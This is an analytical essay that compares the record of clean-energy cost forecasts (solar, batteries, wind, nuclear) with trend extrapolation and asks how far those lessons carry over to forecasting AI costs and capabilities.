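# What underpredicted clean-energy cost declines imply for forecasting AI costs and capabilities

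## The record of energy cost forecasts

A technology cost forecast is an estimate of what one unit of a product, such as a watt of solar panel or a kilowatt-hour of battery storage, will cost in a future year. Governments and companies use these forecasts to decide what to build, and climate researchers use them in models of the whole energy system. Forecasts for solar panels and batteries have mostly been too high, sometimes several times too high. Extending the past rate of decline has usually been more accurate. People who forecast the price and abilities of AI face a similar choice between extending a trend and asking specialists. They can look to the energy record for guidance, although it is more mixed than this summary suggests.

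### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright described how aeroplanes became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. The regularity that now carries his name, also known as the experience curve, holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula:

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production to date, C₀ is the cost when cumulative production was x₀, and w is an exponent that forecasters estimate from past data. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20%. A young technology doubles its cumulative production quickly because little has been produced, while a mature one may take decades to double again.

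Solar panels are the usual example. According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023), the world had installed 0.3 megawatts by 1976, when panels cost $106 a watt, and 578,553 megawatts by 2019, when they cost $0.38 a watt. That is nearly 21 doublings, and those two endpoints give a learning rate of about 24%. Our World in Data quotes 20%, an average over several published studies (a footnote there gets 19.3% from the endpoints, but only because of an arithmetic error). The rate also depends on the years chosen. *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants*, an engineering study, reports 25% for silicon panels over forty years and 32% for 2006 to 2020. These differences compound, so after ten doublings a 20% learning rate leaves 11% of the original cost, while a 32% rate leaves 2%.

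The better-known regularity comes from Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who noticed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applies a generalised version to many technologies, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year and the percentage differs between technologies. If a technology's initial cost is C₀ and its cost falls by a fraction r each year, its cost after t years is C(t) = C₀ × (1 − r)^t. Lithium-ion batteries fit this well. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, an Oxford working paper (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021), reports that their cost fell by 12% a year between 1995 and 2018. At that rate, cost halves about every five and a half years.

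Battery production grew by 30% a year over the same period, doubling roughly every 2.6 years, and the cost fell by about 29% with each doubling. The same history therefore also fits Wright's law with a learning rate of 29%. The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady percentage, but their forecasts differ when that growth rate changes. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so subsidies and new factories can't make it fall faster, whereas Wright's law predicts that costs fall more slowly once production growth slows.

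Past data do little to settle which law is right, because most improving technologies have grown exponentially at a steady rate for decades. In the final version of their paper, published in *Joule* in 2022, Way and colleagues chose Wright's law because more effort ought to produce more effect. They added that cumulative production does not itself cause costs to fall but moves together with things that do, such as research spending. There is some causal evidence that higher production lowers costs, though. Our World in Data cites a study of weapons production in the Second World War, when the war rather than low prices set demand. Costs fell faster as output surged and more slowly once it shrank.

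Neither law describes most products. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of the great majority of technologies has stayed roughly flat, that coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. Anyone who forecasts with a falling cost curve has therefore already chosen a technology whose costs have fallen.

### What the energy models projected

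The most quoted figure on the failure to foresee cheap solar power comes from the same Oxford group. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. These were all the projections reported by nine modelling teams in a joint comparison project. The teams used integrated assessment models, which are large computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate, and whose results inform the UN's climate science panel. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was always below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

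At the average projected rate of decline, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 a decade later. At a 6% annual decline, faster than any of the 2,905 projections, it would have cost $54. Costs actually fell 15% a year, which brought the price to about $20.

Many modellers included Wright's law in their equations, but they also limited how fast the world could install solar panels and set "floor costs", levels below which they assumed the price would never go. They added these limits because a model that calculates the cheapest path over the whole period will otherwise project implausible amounts of solar construction at once if building solar makes it cheaper. But nobody knew where the limits should lie, and every one of them pushed the projections towards slower deployment and higher costs. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors.

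Rough arithmetic shows how restrictive the forecasts' assumptions were. At a learning rate of 20%, costs fall by 2.6% a year if cumulative production doubles every eight and a half years. Way and colleagues found that solar energy supply had grown by an average of 44% a year over the previous thirty years, doubling in less than two years. At the same learning rate, that growth would have reduced costs by about 11% a year, which is much closer to the actual decline but still slower.

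Trend forecasts made at the time did better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, extrapolated from solar electricity costs up to 2009 and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Way and colleagues mention another forecast of 2020 solar costs, made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection from the integrated assessment models or the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their test of roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each using only the cost data available at its starting date, is stronger evidence than a single forecast picked out afterwards, which is weak evidence. They also acknowledge that the models and the IEA do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

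In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the researcher Ryan Wiser recalls that his team expected large American solar projects to cost roughly $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050. Such projects already cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 2022.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Many agencies and modellers would say that their projections describe what follows if certain conditions hold, and so are not forecasts. Often the condition is that governments carry on with the policies they have already adopted or announced. For example, *Clean technology cost projections* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) took many of its IEA cost and capacity figures from the "New Policies Scenario" and, in later editions, the "Stated Policies Scenario" of the agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* explains that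 the official US energy statistics agency also builds its baseline on existing policies, while actual policy kept moving in favour of renewables. Other models work out the cheapest route to a climate target under set assumptions, rather than the most likely future.

Suppose an agency publishes a scenario that assumes no new subsidies, and a government then introduces one. Developers install more panels, and under Wright's law the extra panels bring the cost down further. The agency's projected cost is then too high, though it may have been right for a world without the subsidy. Some of the well-known misses in energy cost forecasts are of this kind, and they are weak evidence about forecasting skill.

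It is hard to say how much of the error policy explains, but it cannot explain all of it. The solar electricity projections that Way and colleagues plotted against observed costs came from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and even these were far too high. Readers have also used the scenarios as forecasts, regardless of how they were labelled. Way and colleagues were inconsistent about the distinction. Their 2021 working paper treats "projection" and "forecast" as interchangeable, while the 2022 version stresses that modellers do not intend their projections as forecasts.

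Way and colleagues' test of Wright's law on past solar, wind and battery data was also conditional on deployment. They estimated the curve from data before each starting date, then supplied the deployment that actually followed, which a forecaster in 2010 could not have known. The test shows that costs followed production, but predicting a price for a given year also requires predicting production, which the agencies got wrong.

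### Experts against trend models

Expert elicitation offers a cleaner test because specialists state directly what they expect. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, has surveyed wind power specialists, asking each for a median cost in a given year and for low and high figures (the 10th and 90th percentiles).

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of expert forecasts with trend extrapolation. They found six technologies with both expert forecasts and observed costs. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, lists them: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two types of electrolyser, the machine that splits water to make hydrogen. Meng and colleagues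 compared the experts' forecasts with those of four statistical models, which extrapolated past cost trends based on either cumulative installed capacity (Wright's law) or time (Moore's law). Each method produced a median and a range for the cost in 2019, starting from various years up to ten years earlier.

The trend models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the observed 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. But the medians of both methods were too high for five of the six, because costs had fallen faster than the experts expected and faster than the past trend implied.

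The models probably beat the experts partly because their ranges were wider. In the forecasts for 2030 that Meng and colleagues made alongside the test, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, and a narrow range is more likely to miss the real value. Similarly, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier reviews that the real value falls outside experts' stated ranges too often. This reflects overconfidence more than a bias in one direction, and forecasters can correct for it while still using experts. The width of the ranges does not explain how far the medians were from the real values.

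Meng and her co-authors do not take the result as evidence that models beat experts in all or even most cases. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, they point out that the comparison covered few technologies and that some of the expert forecasts did include the observed value. Laura Diaz Anadon, the senior author, adds that the study looked at one period and at energy technologies whose costs are correlated.

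Two of the six technologies are wind turbines and two are electrolysers, and all the forecasts were tested against outcomes from the same year. Meng and colleagues suspect that the shared miss came from structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If they are right, the five misses are largely one event observed five times. The study then supports only the claim that trend models did better than specialists in a decade when policy sped up change across the sector. It gives no reason to expect future surprises to go in the same direction.

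Most of the wind specialists whom Berkeley Lab surveyed in 2015 did not anticipate the fall in costs over the next five years. Extending the long-term trend would also have underpredicted it. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35 to 46% over that period, two to four times the long-term rate.

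For a technology with hardly any sales, there is no past trend to extend, and experts may be the only source. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 to get around experts' weakness at predicting prices. They ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, then look up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar answers. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power (plants that use mirrors to collect heat), the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

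### Projections since 2020

By 2020 the old misses were common knowledge among energy researchers. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Are we too pessimistic?*, a review in the journal *Applied Energy*, checked whether newer work had improved. They gathered 40 studies with more than 150 scenarios, all published from 2020 onwards, and compared the projected costs with market data. The investment costs look like this, in inflation-adjusted US dollars per kilowatt (per kilowatt-hour for batteries):

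| Technology | Recent observed cost | Projected for 2030 | Projected for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar plants | about 500 | 350–1,050 | 160–630 |
| Rooftop solar | about 880 | 530–1,010 | 330–685 |
| Onshore wind | about 1,300 | 940–1,660 | 820–1,570 |
| Offshore wind | about 3,500 | 1,700–3,700 | 1,300–2,900 |
| Lithium-ion storage | about 100 | 125–180 | 75–115 |

Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues conclude that most projections for 2050 are close to costs already observed. The figures support this for large solar plants and batteries, and battery storage already costs less than the whole projected range for 2030. The match is looser for onshore wind because its observed costs vary so much between countries. Rooftop solar and offshore wind still cost more than their projected ranges for 2050, so the figures don't support the conclusion for these two. On one measure, projections for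 rooftop solar were even too low, since the average cost of its electricity over a system's lifetime was higher than the highest projection.

Geography also complicates the comparison, because about half of the studies cover a single country or region, while the observed costs are mostly global averages. American solar projects cost about $1,000 per kilowatt in 2022, roughly twice the global figure for the end of 2023, so a projection for the United States that exceeds the global average is not necessarily wrong. But such mismatches do not easily explain the revisions by individual institutions. In 2015, NREL expected large American solar plants to cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, and its 2024 projection for the same year was $700.

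Few of the 40 studies explained their forecasting methods, but almost all of those that did had used learning curves. These forecasts still overestimated costs because of their inputs. Some started from out-of-date prices. One IEA battery projection, for example, applied a 16% learning rate, which the reviewers consider defensible, to an assumed 2015 cost that was too high. Others assumed low learning rates. *The future arrived early*, a pv magazine column by several of the same researchers, argues that learning rates for solar panels and batteries have stayed fairly stable, but that forecasters allow for too few doublings of production, which has grown far more than they assumed.

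### Some AI terms

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost recurs with every request. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability available at the time, so the models that qualify change as developers release stronger ones.

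## What "trust the trend over the experts" claims

People who conclude from the solar record that forecasters should trust the trend over the experts may mean any of three things: that experts are biased toward expecting too little change, that extending a past rate of change gives more accurate forecasts than asking specialists does, or that the current trend will continue. The energy record supports some of these claims better than others, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

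A forecasting method can have smaller errors than the experts and still be biased, meaning that its errors usually fall on the same side of the outcome. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* found that trend models beat the specialists, but the trend itself did not continue, because costs mostly fell faster than either had forecast.

Offshore wind is a similar case. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) compares actual costs with three kinds of projection: expert elicitation, learning curves, and engineering assessments, which estimate the cost of each component separately. From 2014, the cost of offshore wind power fell faster than all three had projected. But the cost of nuclear power rose faster than any of the three had projected. A forecaster who had learned from wind to lower every expert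 estimate would have made the nuclear forecast worse. Gambhir and his colleagues chose the two technologies as a contrast, so the comparison is little evidence of how common each error is, but it does show that experts don't always underestimate progress.

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake too. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* followed up 40 technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales after ten to fifteen years. (Sales are a different test from cost, and some of the 40 may simply need longer.)

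In AI, people argue mostly about whether the trend will continue. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, accuses extrapolators of a "trillion pound baby fallacy": a baby doubles its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling until college. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that forecasters are bad at predicting when. Its examples include the International Energy Agency's outlooks for solar installation, which repeatedly showed growth levelling off almost immediately.

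For a process that nobody understands, the blog recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is t / (t + s). Counting AI's present trend from 2019 gives t = 7, so the chance of a break within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance of a break within seven years is 50%. These odds are a good reason to doubt that the trend is sure to end soon, but they are far from a guarantee that it will continue. They also don't indicate whether a break would mean slower or faster progress.

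Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without believing that it will continue. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* forecast that solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of that range is nearly twice the 6 cents that the same paper forecast for 2020, so the range allowed for the possibility that costs would stop falling or rise.

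### Ramez Naam's solar forecasts

The technology writer Ramez Naam was an early public believer in the solar trend, but his forecast was still too cautious. In 2011, in Scientific American's *Smaller, cheaper, faster*, he calculated that if solar cells kept getting 7% cheaper each year, the thirty-year average, they would cost just over 50 cents a watt in twenty years. Econlib's *Solar Power* (2011) quoted that rate and contrasted it with computing power per dollar, which doubles every few years. A price falling 7% a year takes nine and a half years to halve. By 2019, whole panels, which cost more than the cells inside them, were selling for $0.38 a watt, according to Our World in Data, so prices had fallen below his forecast about twelve years early.

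Naam (2015) made another forecast, this time of the price of solar electricity if current rates of improvement held. In *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*, Naam (2020) compared his forecasts with actual prices. He recalls that each forecast had been more optimistic than any other he had seen. Yet solar electricity in 2020 cost less than half of what he had forecast in 2011, and it had reached its 2020 price seven to ten years ahead of his 2015 forecast. The International Energy Agency's 2010 forecast was more than four times too high. Naam's extrapolation was much more accurate than the agency's forecast, but it was also too high.

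Part of the error in Naam's 2015 forecast came from using American solar capacity to estimate the learning rate. He used it because he was studying American prices, and got a rate of 16%. But manufacturers sell panels and inverters worldwide and learn from all of those sales. When he reran the same years with worldwide capacity, the rate was 36%. The two figures imply that American capacity had doubled about two and a half times for each worldwide doubling, so the same fall in price was spread over more doublings and the learning rate looked lower. With the higher rate, his forecast for new American projects in 2020 would still have been too high, but by about 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 1.5.

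The problem is general. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that equally defensible ways of counting experience lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

The choice of years matters as much. *Cheap Solar Power*, by an energy researcher who had long been sceptical of solar, describes an analysis from 2011 in which the learning curve seemed to be flattening, after a decade in which installations grew quickly and panel prices barely moved. Anyone who gave most weight to the latest data would have made the same mistake. According to *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, industry experts at about that time regarded the recent rise in prices as a short-lived aberration. They were right, so trusting the trend also requires judgement about which trend to trust. Naam judged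 this better than the official agencies did, but still not well enough.

His scoring deserves some caution because he graded himself and invests in clean energy. He also warns that part of the fall in solar prices probably came from lower borrowing costs and profit margins, neither of which can fall below zero.

### The inference from energy to AI

Several writers draw the parallel with AI directly. Duraisamy's June 2026 blog post, *Ode to relentless engineering*, groups AI with solar panels, batteries and exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, and concludes that "engineering is underestimated". In 2008 an IBM executive said that an exascale machine built only from ordinary processors could need two gigawatts of power. Today's machines need about 20 megawatts, a hundredth of that. But the two-gigawatt figure was itself an extrapolation, made by scaling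 up the computers of the day. The example therefore shows people expecting too little change, but it also shows that extrapolating from whatever data is available can mislead. Duraisamy concedes that he picked his examples and that other promising technologies never scaled.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a Substack essay, argues that people underestimated solar because they failed to consider exponential growth, and that they are now doing the same with AI. It also cites Covid, where people who extrapolated the early case counts saw the pandemic coming, but admits that the argument is weaker for AI. Epidemics are a mixed precedent. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, most experts predicted too few Covid infections and deaths, and laypeople did worse, but experts had predicted too many in the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

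Other well-known advocates of trendlines argue from AI's own history. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues similarly in a post called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". Both claim that a trend will continue, and the energy record supports this claim least of the three.

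Anyone who does want to carry the energy lesson over to AI needs some or all of these premises:

1. Forecasters can measure some quantity in AI that keeps the same meaning over time, as dollars per watt does for solar panels.
2. The history of that quantity is long enough to show both its usual rate of change and how far it strays from that rate.
3. AI belongs with the technologies that kept to their trends, such as solar panels and batteries, and not with nuclear power or the many products whose costs stayed flat.
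4. AI experts share the energy experts' bias and expect too little change.
5. Trends in cost are a guide to what AI systems will be able to do.

The number of these claims a forecaster needs depends on the conclusion. A forecaster needs a stable measure and enough history to extrapolate a price with realistic error margins. Being confident that the present rate will hold also requires a reason to put AI in the same class as solar panels. The experts' bias matters to a forecaster who plans to correct or discount their numbers.

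The link from cost to ability has no real counterpart in energy. A cheap solar panel makes the same electricity as an expensive one, so forecasters only had to get the price right. In AI, people often want to know when a system will be able to do something new, and they can't predict that from the falling price of an existing ability alone.

If one of these premises fails, the AI forecast may still be right, but it has to rest on evidence from AI. Marcus cites Naam as a fellow critic of extrapolating AI's doublings, which suggests that Naam does not think his solar reasoning transfers directly to AI.

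### Why energy forecasters erred

Whether AI experts share the energy experts' bias depends partly on what caused it. Ajay Gambhir, who led the comparison of wind and nuclear forecasts, offered a social explanation to the business news site Quartz in 2021. He said experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast. This would explain why so many forecasts erred in the same direction, but it is an insider's impression rather than a measurement.

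AI researchers may once have felt the same pressure. Aschenbrenner writes that the people who trusted the trendlines "were scoffed at". But he published his forecast for 2027 under his own name and it drew wide attention, so fear of ridicule seems unlikely to make forecasters like him lower their predictions. It could still restrain academics or civil servants, whose colleagues may think less of them for a wild guess than for a dull one.

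The overconfidence that Savage and colleagues reported is easier to document. The Covid study found it among its experts too: fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that should have held 75% of them. Since experts in both energy and epidemiology were overconfident, AI experts probably are too, but that gives no reason to expect faster progress. Gambhir and colleagues also list anchoring, the tendency to move too little from a starting estimate. If that estimate is today's cost and costs are falling fast, anchoring makes cost forecasts too high.

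Expert forecasts went wrong partly because of the questions experts were asked. Gambhir and colleagues looked at a synthesis of 13 expert surveys on energy costs and found that every survey asked how research funding would affect costs, but none discussed the effect of building more. For solar panels, that left out a large part of why costs fell.

Much of the remaining error came from modellers' inputs. Naam gives the example of the Energy Information Administration, the official US energy statistics agency. In 2010 it assumed that solar costs would fall by 15% with each of the next three doublings of capacity and by 8% with each doubling after that. By 2020, after a decade of steep falls, it had updated its starting point but still expected the decline to slow soon, assuming 20% for one doubling and 10% for each one after that. Over six doublings, the 2010 assumptions leave 48% of the starting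 cost and the 2020 assumptions leave 47%. A learning rate of 30% per doubling, which Naam adopted as a cautious figure, leaves 12%.

In a master's thesis on climate-economy models, Henze (2023) found similar settings elsewhere, including capital and operating costs that never changed and cost penalties for industries that grew quickly. These modellers understood exponential decline, since many had written learning curves into their equations. The energy record therefore fits poorly with the claim in FAI's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* that repeated underestimates of AI come from "exponential blindness".

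Naam also blames old data. He points out that most academic studies of solar learning rates stopped at 2011, and so covered only the first tenth of all the solar capacity built by 2020. Old data does give a forecast an outdated starting price, but it matters less for the learning rate, which is the fall in price with each doubling of cumulative capacity. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, and capacity doubled about 21 times between 1976 and 2019, so those studies covered most of the relevant history.

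Outdated inputs are a bigger danger in AI forecasting than in energy forecasting because the figures change faster. When costs fall by 15% a year, as solar system costs did in the 2010s, a two-year-old figure is 38% too high. One common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the rate that *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses, a two-year-old figure is too low by a factor of eleven. If it doubles every four months, the factor is 64. Forecasters who rely on published papers are therefore likely to lag behind. Those inside AI companies have much less excuse, because they can see models before release.

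### What the experts stand to gain

Those insiders have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress, because such forecasts help their firms raise money, hire staff and win customers. Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most tasks, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Schrittwieser, whom the podcast *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* interviewed about his post, works for a company that sells AI models. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that the insiders tend to predict too little change.

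A financial stake in fast progress doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will overestimate it. Naam had invested in clean energy and still forecast solar prices that were too high. He also doubts that bad faith explains the International Energy Agency's errors, and describes the agency as full of talented people trying to model something complicated.

People close to a technology may expect more from it even when they have no financial stake in it. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting methods in health care, describes an analysis of two large technology surveys from the 1990s, one German and one Austrian. The experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat less knowledgeable. The review also reports that expertise can make forecasts more accurate, so some of that optimism may be justified.

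In AI, the contrast between trends and experts is blurred because many prominent experts extrapolate from trends. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes between forecasting AI by extending past capabilities and forecasting it from first principles, for example from the capabilities and resource use of the human brain or the amount of training data available for a task. An AI specialist may use either method, and a survey that collects only dates won't show which. When Schrittwieser extends a trendline, he is both an expert and a trend forecaster, so "trust the trend over the experts" doesn't help us decide whether to believe him.

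For solar power, correcting for the experts' bias meant expecting prices to fall faster than the experts forecast. In AI, the same correction could make forecasts less accurate if the most prominent ones come from people who already expect too much progress. Forecasters can tell which way to adjust only by scoring AI forecasts against outcomes, separately for insiders and outsiders.

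## Which technologies kept to their cost trends, and whether AI resembles them

To apply the solar lesson to AI, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Judging by solar panels and batteries, AI will keep getting cheaper, but judging by nuclear power, it might not. Picking whichever seems more like AI makes wishful thinking easy. It is safer to start with every technology that has usable data and then ask what distinguishes the ones that got cheaper.

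### What the databases contain

Nagy and colleagues took this approach in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, the paper that forecast solar electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. They collected 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They then compared six formulas for predicting cost. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. A fourth, from Goddard, used only the current year's production, on the theory that savings come from bigger factories rather than from experience. The fifth combined annual and cumulative production, and the sixth combined time and cumulative production.

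They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a starting year, fitted each formula to earlier data, and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. The formula combining time with cumulative production matched past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was worse over short periods, and Moore's law was slightly worse over long ones.

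All five formulas were close in accuracy, though. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so a forecaster gains far more from knowing what kind of technology AI is than from choosing the right formula. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty, assuming the error model uses base-10 logarithms, as the paper's charts do.

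These results apply to technologies with recorded costs and production. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, as long as a series had at least ten unbroken years of costs and production in a constant unit, which excluded any product that failed after three years. They mention that annual production rarely fell much for anything in their database. Production falls when a product fails commercially, so the sample probably leans towards commercial successes.

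Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. Forty-three are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. The chemical data come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many of the chemicals. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, gas-fired power, corn and nuclear electricity.

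This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they applied the filter to each complete series. A forecaster at the start of a series could not have known whether the technology would pass. Their reported accuracy is therefore for technologies that turned out to improve, and it is not yet clear whether AI's costs will behave that way. However, they report that their basic results changed little when they removed various data.

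Patents offer a broader sample, because inventors also patent products that never sell. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Magee, 2020) sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 groups by function and underlying knowledge, and estimated a yearly rate of improvement for each. The fastest groups were mostly based on software, a favourable sign for AI. But these are estimates of performance rather than records of cost, and performance can improve without the price falling.

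Comparing AI with solar panels alone also means comparing it with an unusually favourable example, even among energy technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reviews the uncertainty ranges for learning rates in earlier studies. Only for solar panels was the range entirely above zero in every study. For wind, hydropower, nuclear, bioenergy, and coal and gas generation, at least some studies could not rule out that costs stayed flat or rose as capacity grew.

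### Nuclear power

Commercial nuclear power and practical solar panels both date from the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of American nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. Farmer and Lafond, citing Cooper (2009), report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Nuclear forecasters repeatedly underestimated costs, while solar forecasters repeatedly overestimated them. Farmer and Lafond suggest that expert forecasts can go wrong because of shared information, herding or vested interest, though they don't show which of these affected nuclear forecasts. If vested interest was the main cause, AI companies' own forecasts may resemble the nuclear forecasts more than the solar ones.

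The nuclear record is less damaging to trend extrapolation. Reactor costs were rising, so a forecaster who extended the trend would at least have expected them to keep rising. The people who got it wrong assumed that reactors would get cheaper because new technologies usually do. In the first years, they had no cost history to check that assumption against.

Costs also depended on how each country built its reactors. According to the geothermal study, France in the 1970s and 1980s, and later South Korea, built series of standard reactors with a stable group of suppliers, and their construction costs held steady or fell. American utilities adapted designs to each site, and costs climbed, partly because of regulation. The French figures are disputed. Arnulf Grubler, an energy researcher, argued in 2010 that French construction costs had also risen substantially despite standardisation, and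 later re-estimates found a smaller rise. Even on the most favourable reading, standardisation kept French costs under control but did not produce a decline like that of solar panels.

### Small products and large projects

The best-supported explanation for these differences is that manufacturers learn quickly from small, standard products and slowly from large, one-off projects. A factory that makes millions of solar panels can test a change quickly and, if it works, use it in every later panel, while a company that builds a power station may wait years for its next chance to try one. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonisation* (Wilson, 2023) calls the small, standard technologies "granular" and the large, one-off ones "lumpy", and reports that granular technologies learn faster and spread sooner.

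Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, split this idea into two scales, each with three levels. Design complexity depends on how many components a product has and how strongly they affect one another. The need for customisation is how far the builder must adapt the product to each place. Solar panels and LEDs are simple and standardised, so they learn fastest. Wind turbines are in the middle because manufacturers use a common core and adapt the details to the local climate. Today's nuclear plants are both highly complex and highly customised. A technology at the top of either scale is in the slow group.

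In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, Schmidt suggests judging a technology's complexity by how many other components have to change when an engineer replaces one. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but longer blades on a wind turbine put more strain on everything that holds them up. By this test a phone is less complex than a turbine, even though it has many parts.

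A simple design isn't enough, however. Schmidt points out that nobody expects stone axes to become dramatically cheaper, because making one takes only a few steps, which leaves little to improve. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and much of the fall in solar costs came from changes to those steps, such as slicing the silicon thinner and wasting less of it, while the panel's design changed little.

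Malhotra calls the scheme a heuristic, which seems right given the evidence. The pair analysed 12 low-carbon technologies, according to a summary from IIT Delhi, his university. They drew up the scales after reviewing those technologies' learning rates, and explaining known results is easier than predicting a new one.

Sievert and colleagues' method of rating design features came closer to a real test, because its cost ranges mostly overlapped with actual costs. But they tested it on only three technologies, and the experts may have rated solar panels as simple partly because they already knew how cheap the panels had become.

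Geothermal power will be a harder test, because the outcome is still unknown. The geothermal study used cost data from 206 plants and found a global learning rate of minus 20%, meaning that costs rose by about a fifth with each doubling of capacity. The 90% range is wide, from minus 41% to minus 3%. Developers hope to reverse this trend with two newer designs, one that fractures hot rock to let water through and one that circulates fluid through sealed wells. Experts rated both as more complex than existing plants and at best only slightly less in need of customisation. The study concludes that neither is likely to get cheaper quickly worldwide. The International Energy Agency, which asked experts about costs directly, projects falls of up to 80% by 2035, when it should be clearer whether experts' ratings of the designs or their cost estimates were the better basis for a forecast.

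### Sorting the parts of AI

AI combines products and projects, so it makes more sense to place its parts on these scales than to place AI as a whole. Sievert and colleagues did something similar for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, estimating the future cost of each component separately and then adding the cost of fitting them together and running the plant. According to Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped*, some of those components, such as compressors, are mature products that manufacturers can't make much cheaper.

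The table below applies Malhotra and Schmidt's two scales to AI. The placements are judgements, without expert ratings behind them.

| Part of AI | Design complexity | Need for customisation | Nearest energy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | high, but engineers can simulate it | low | solar panels |
| Copies of a trained model | copying adds none | very low | none |
| Software methods | varies | usually low | none |
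| Frontier training runs | high | high | first-of-a-kind plants |
| Gigawatt data centres | medium to high | medium to high | large power plants |

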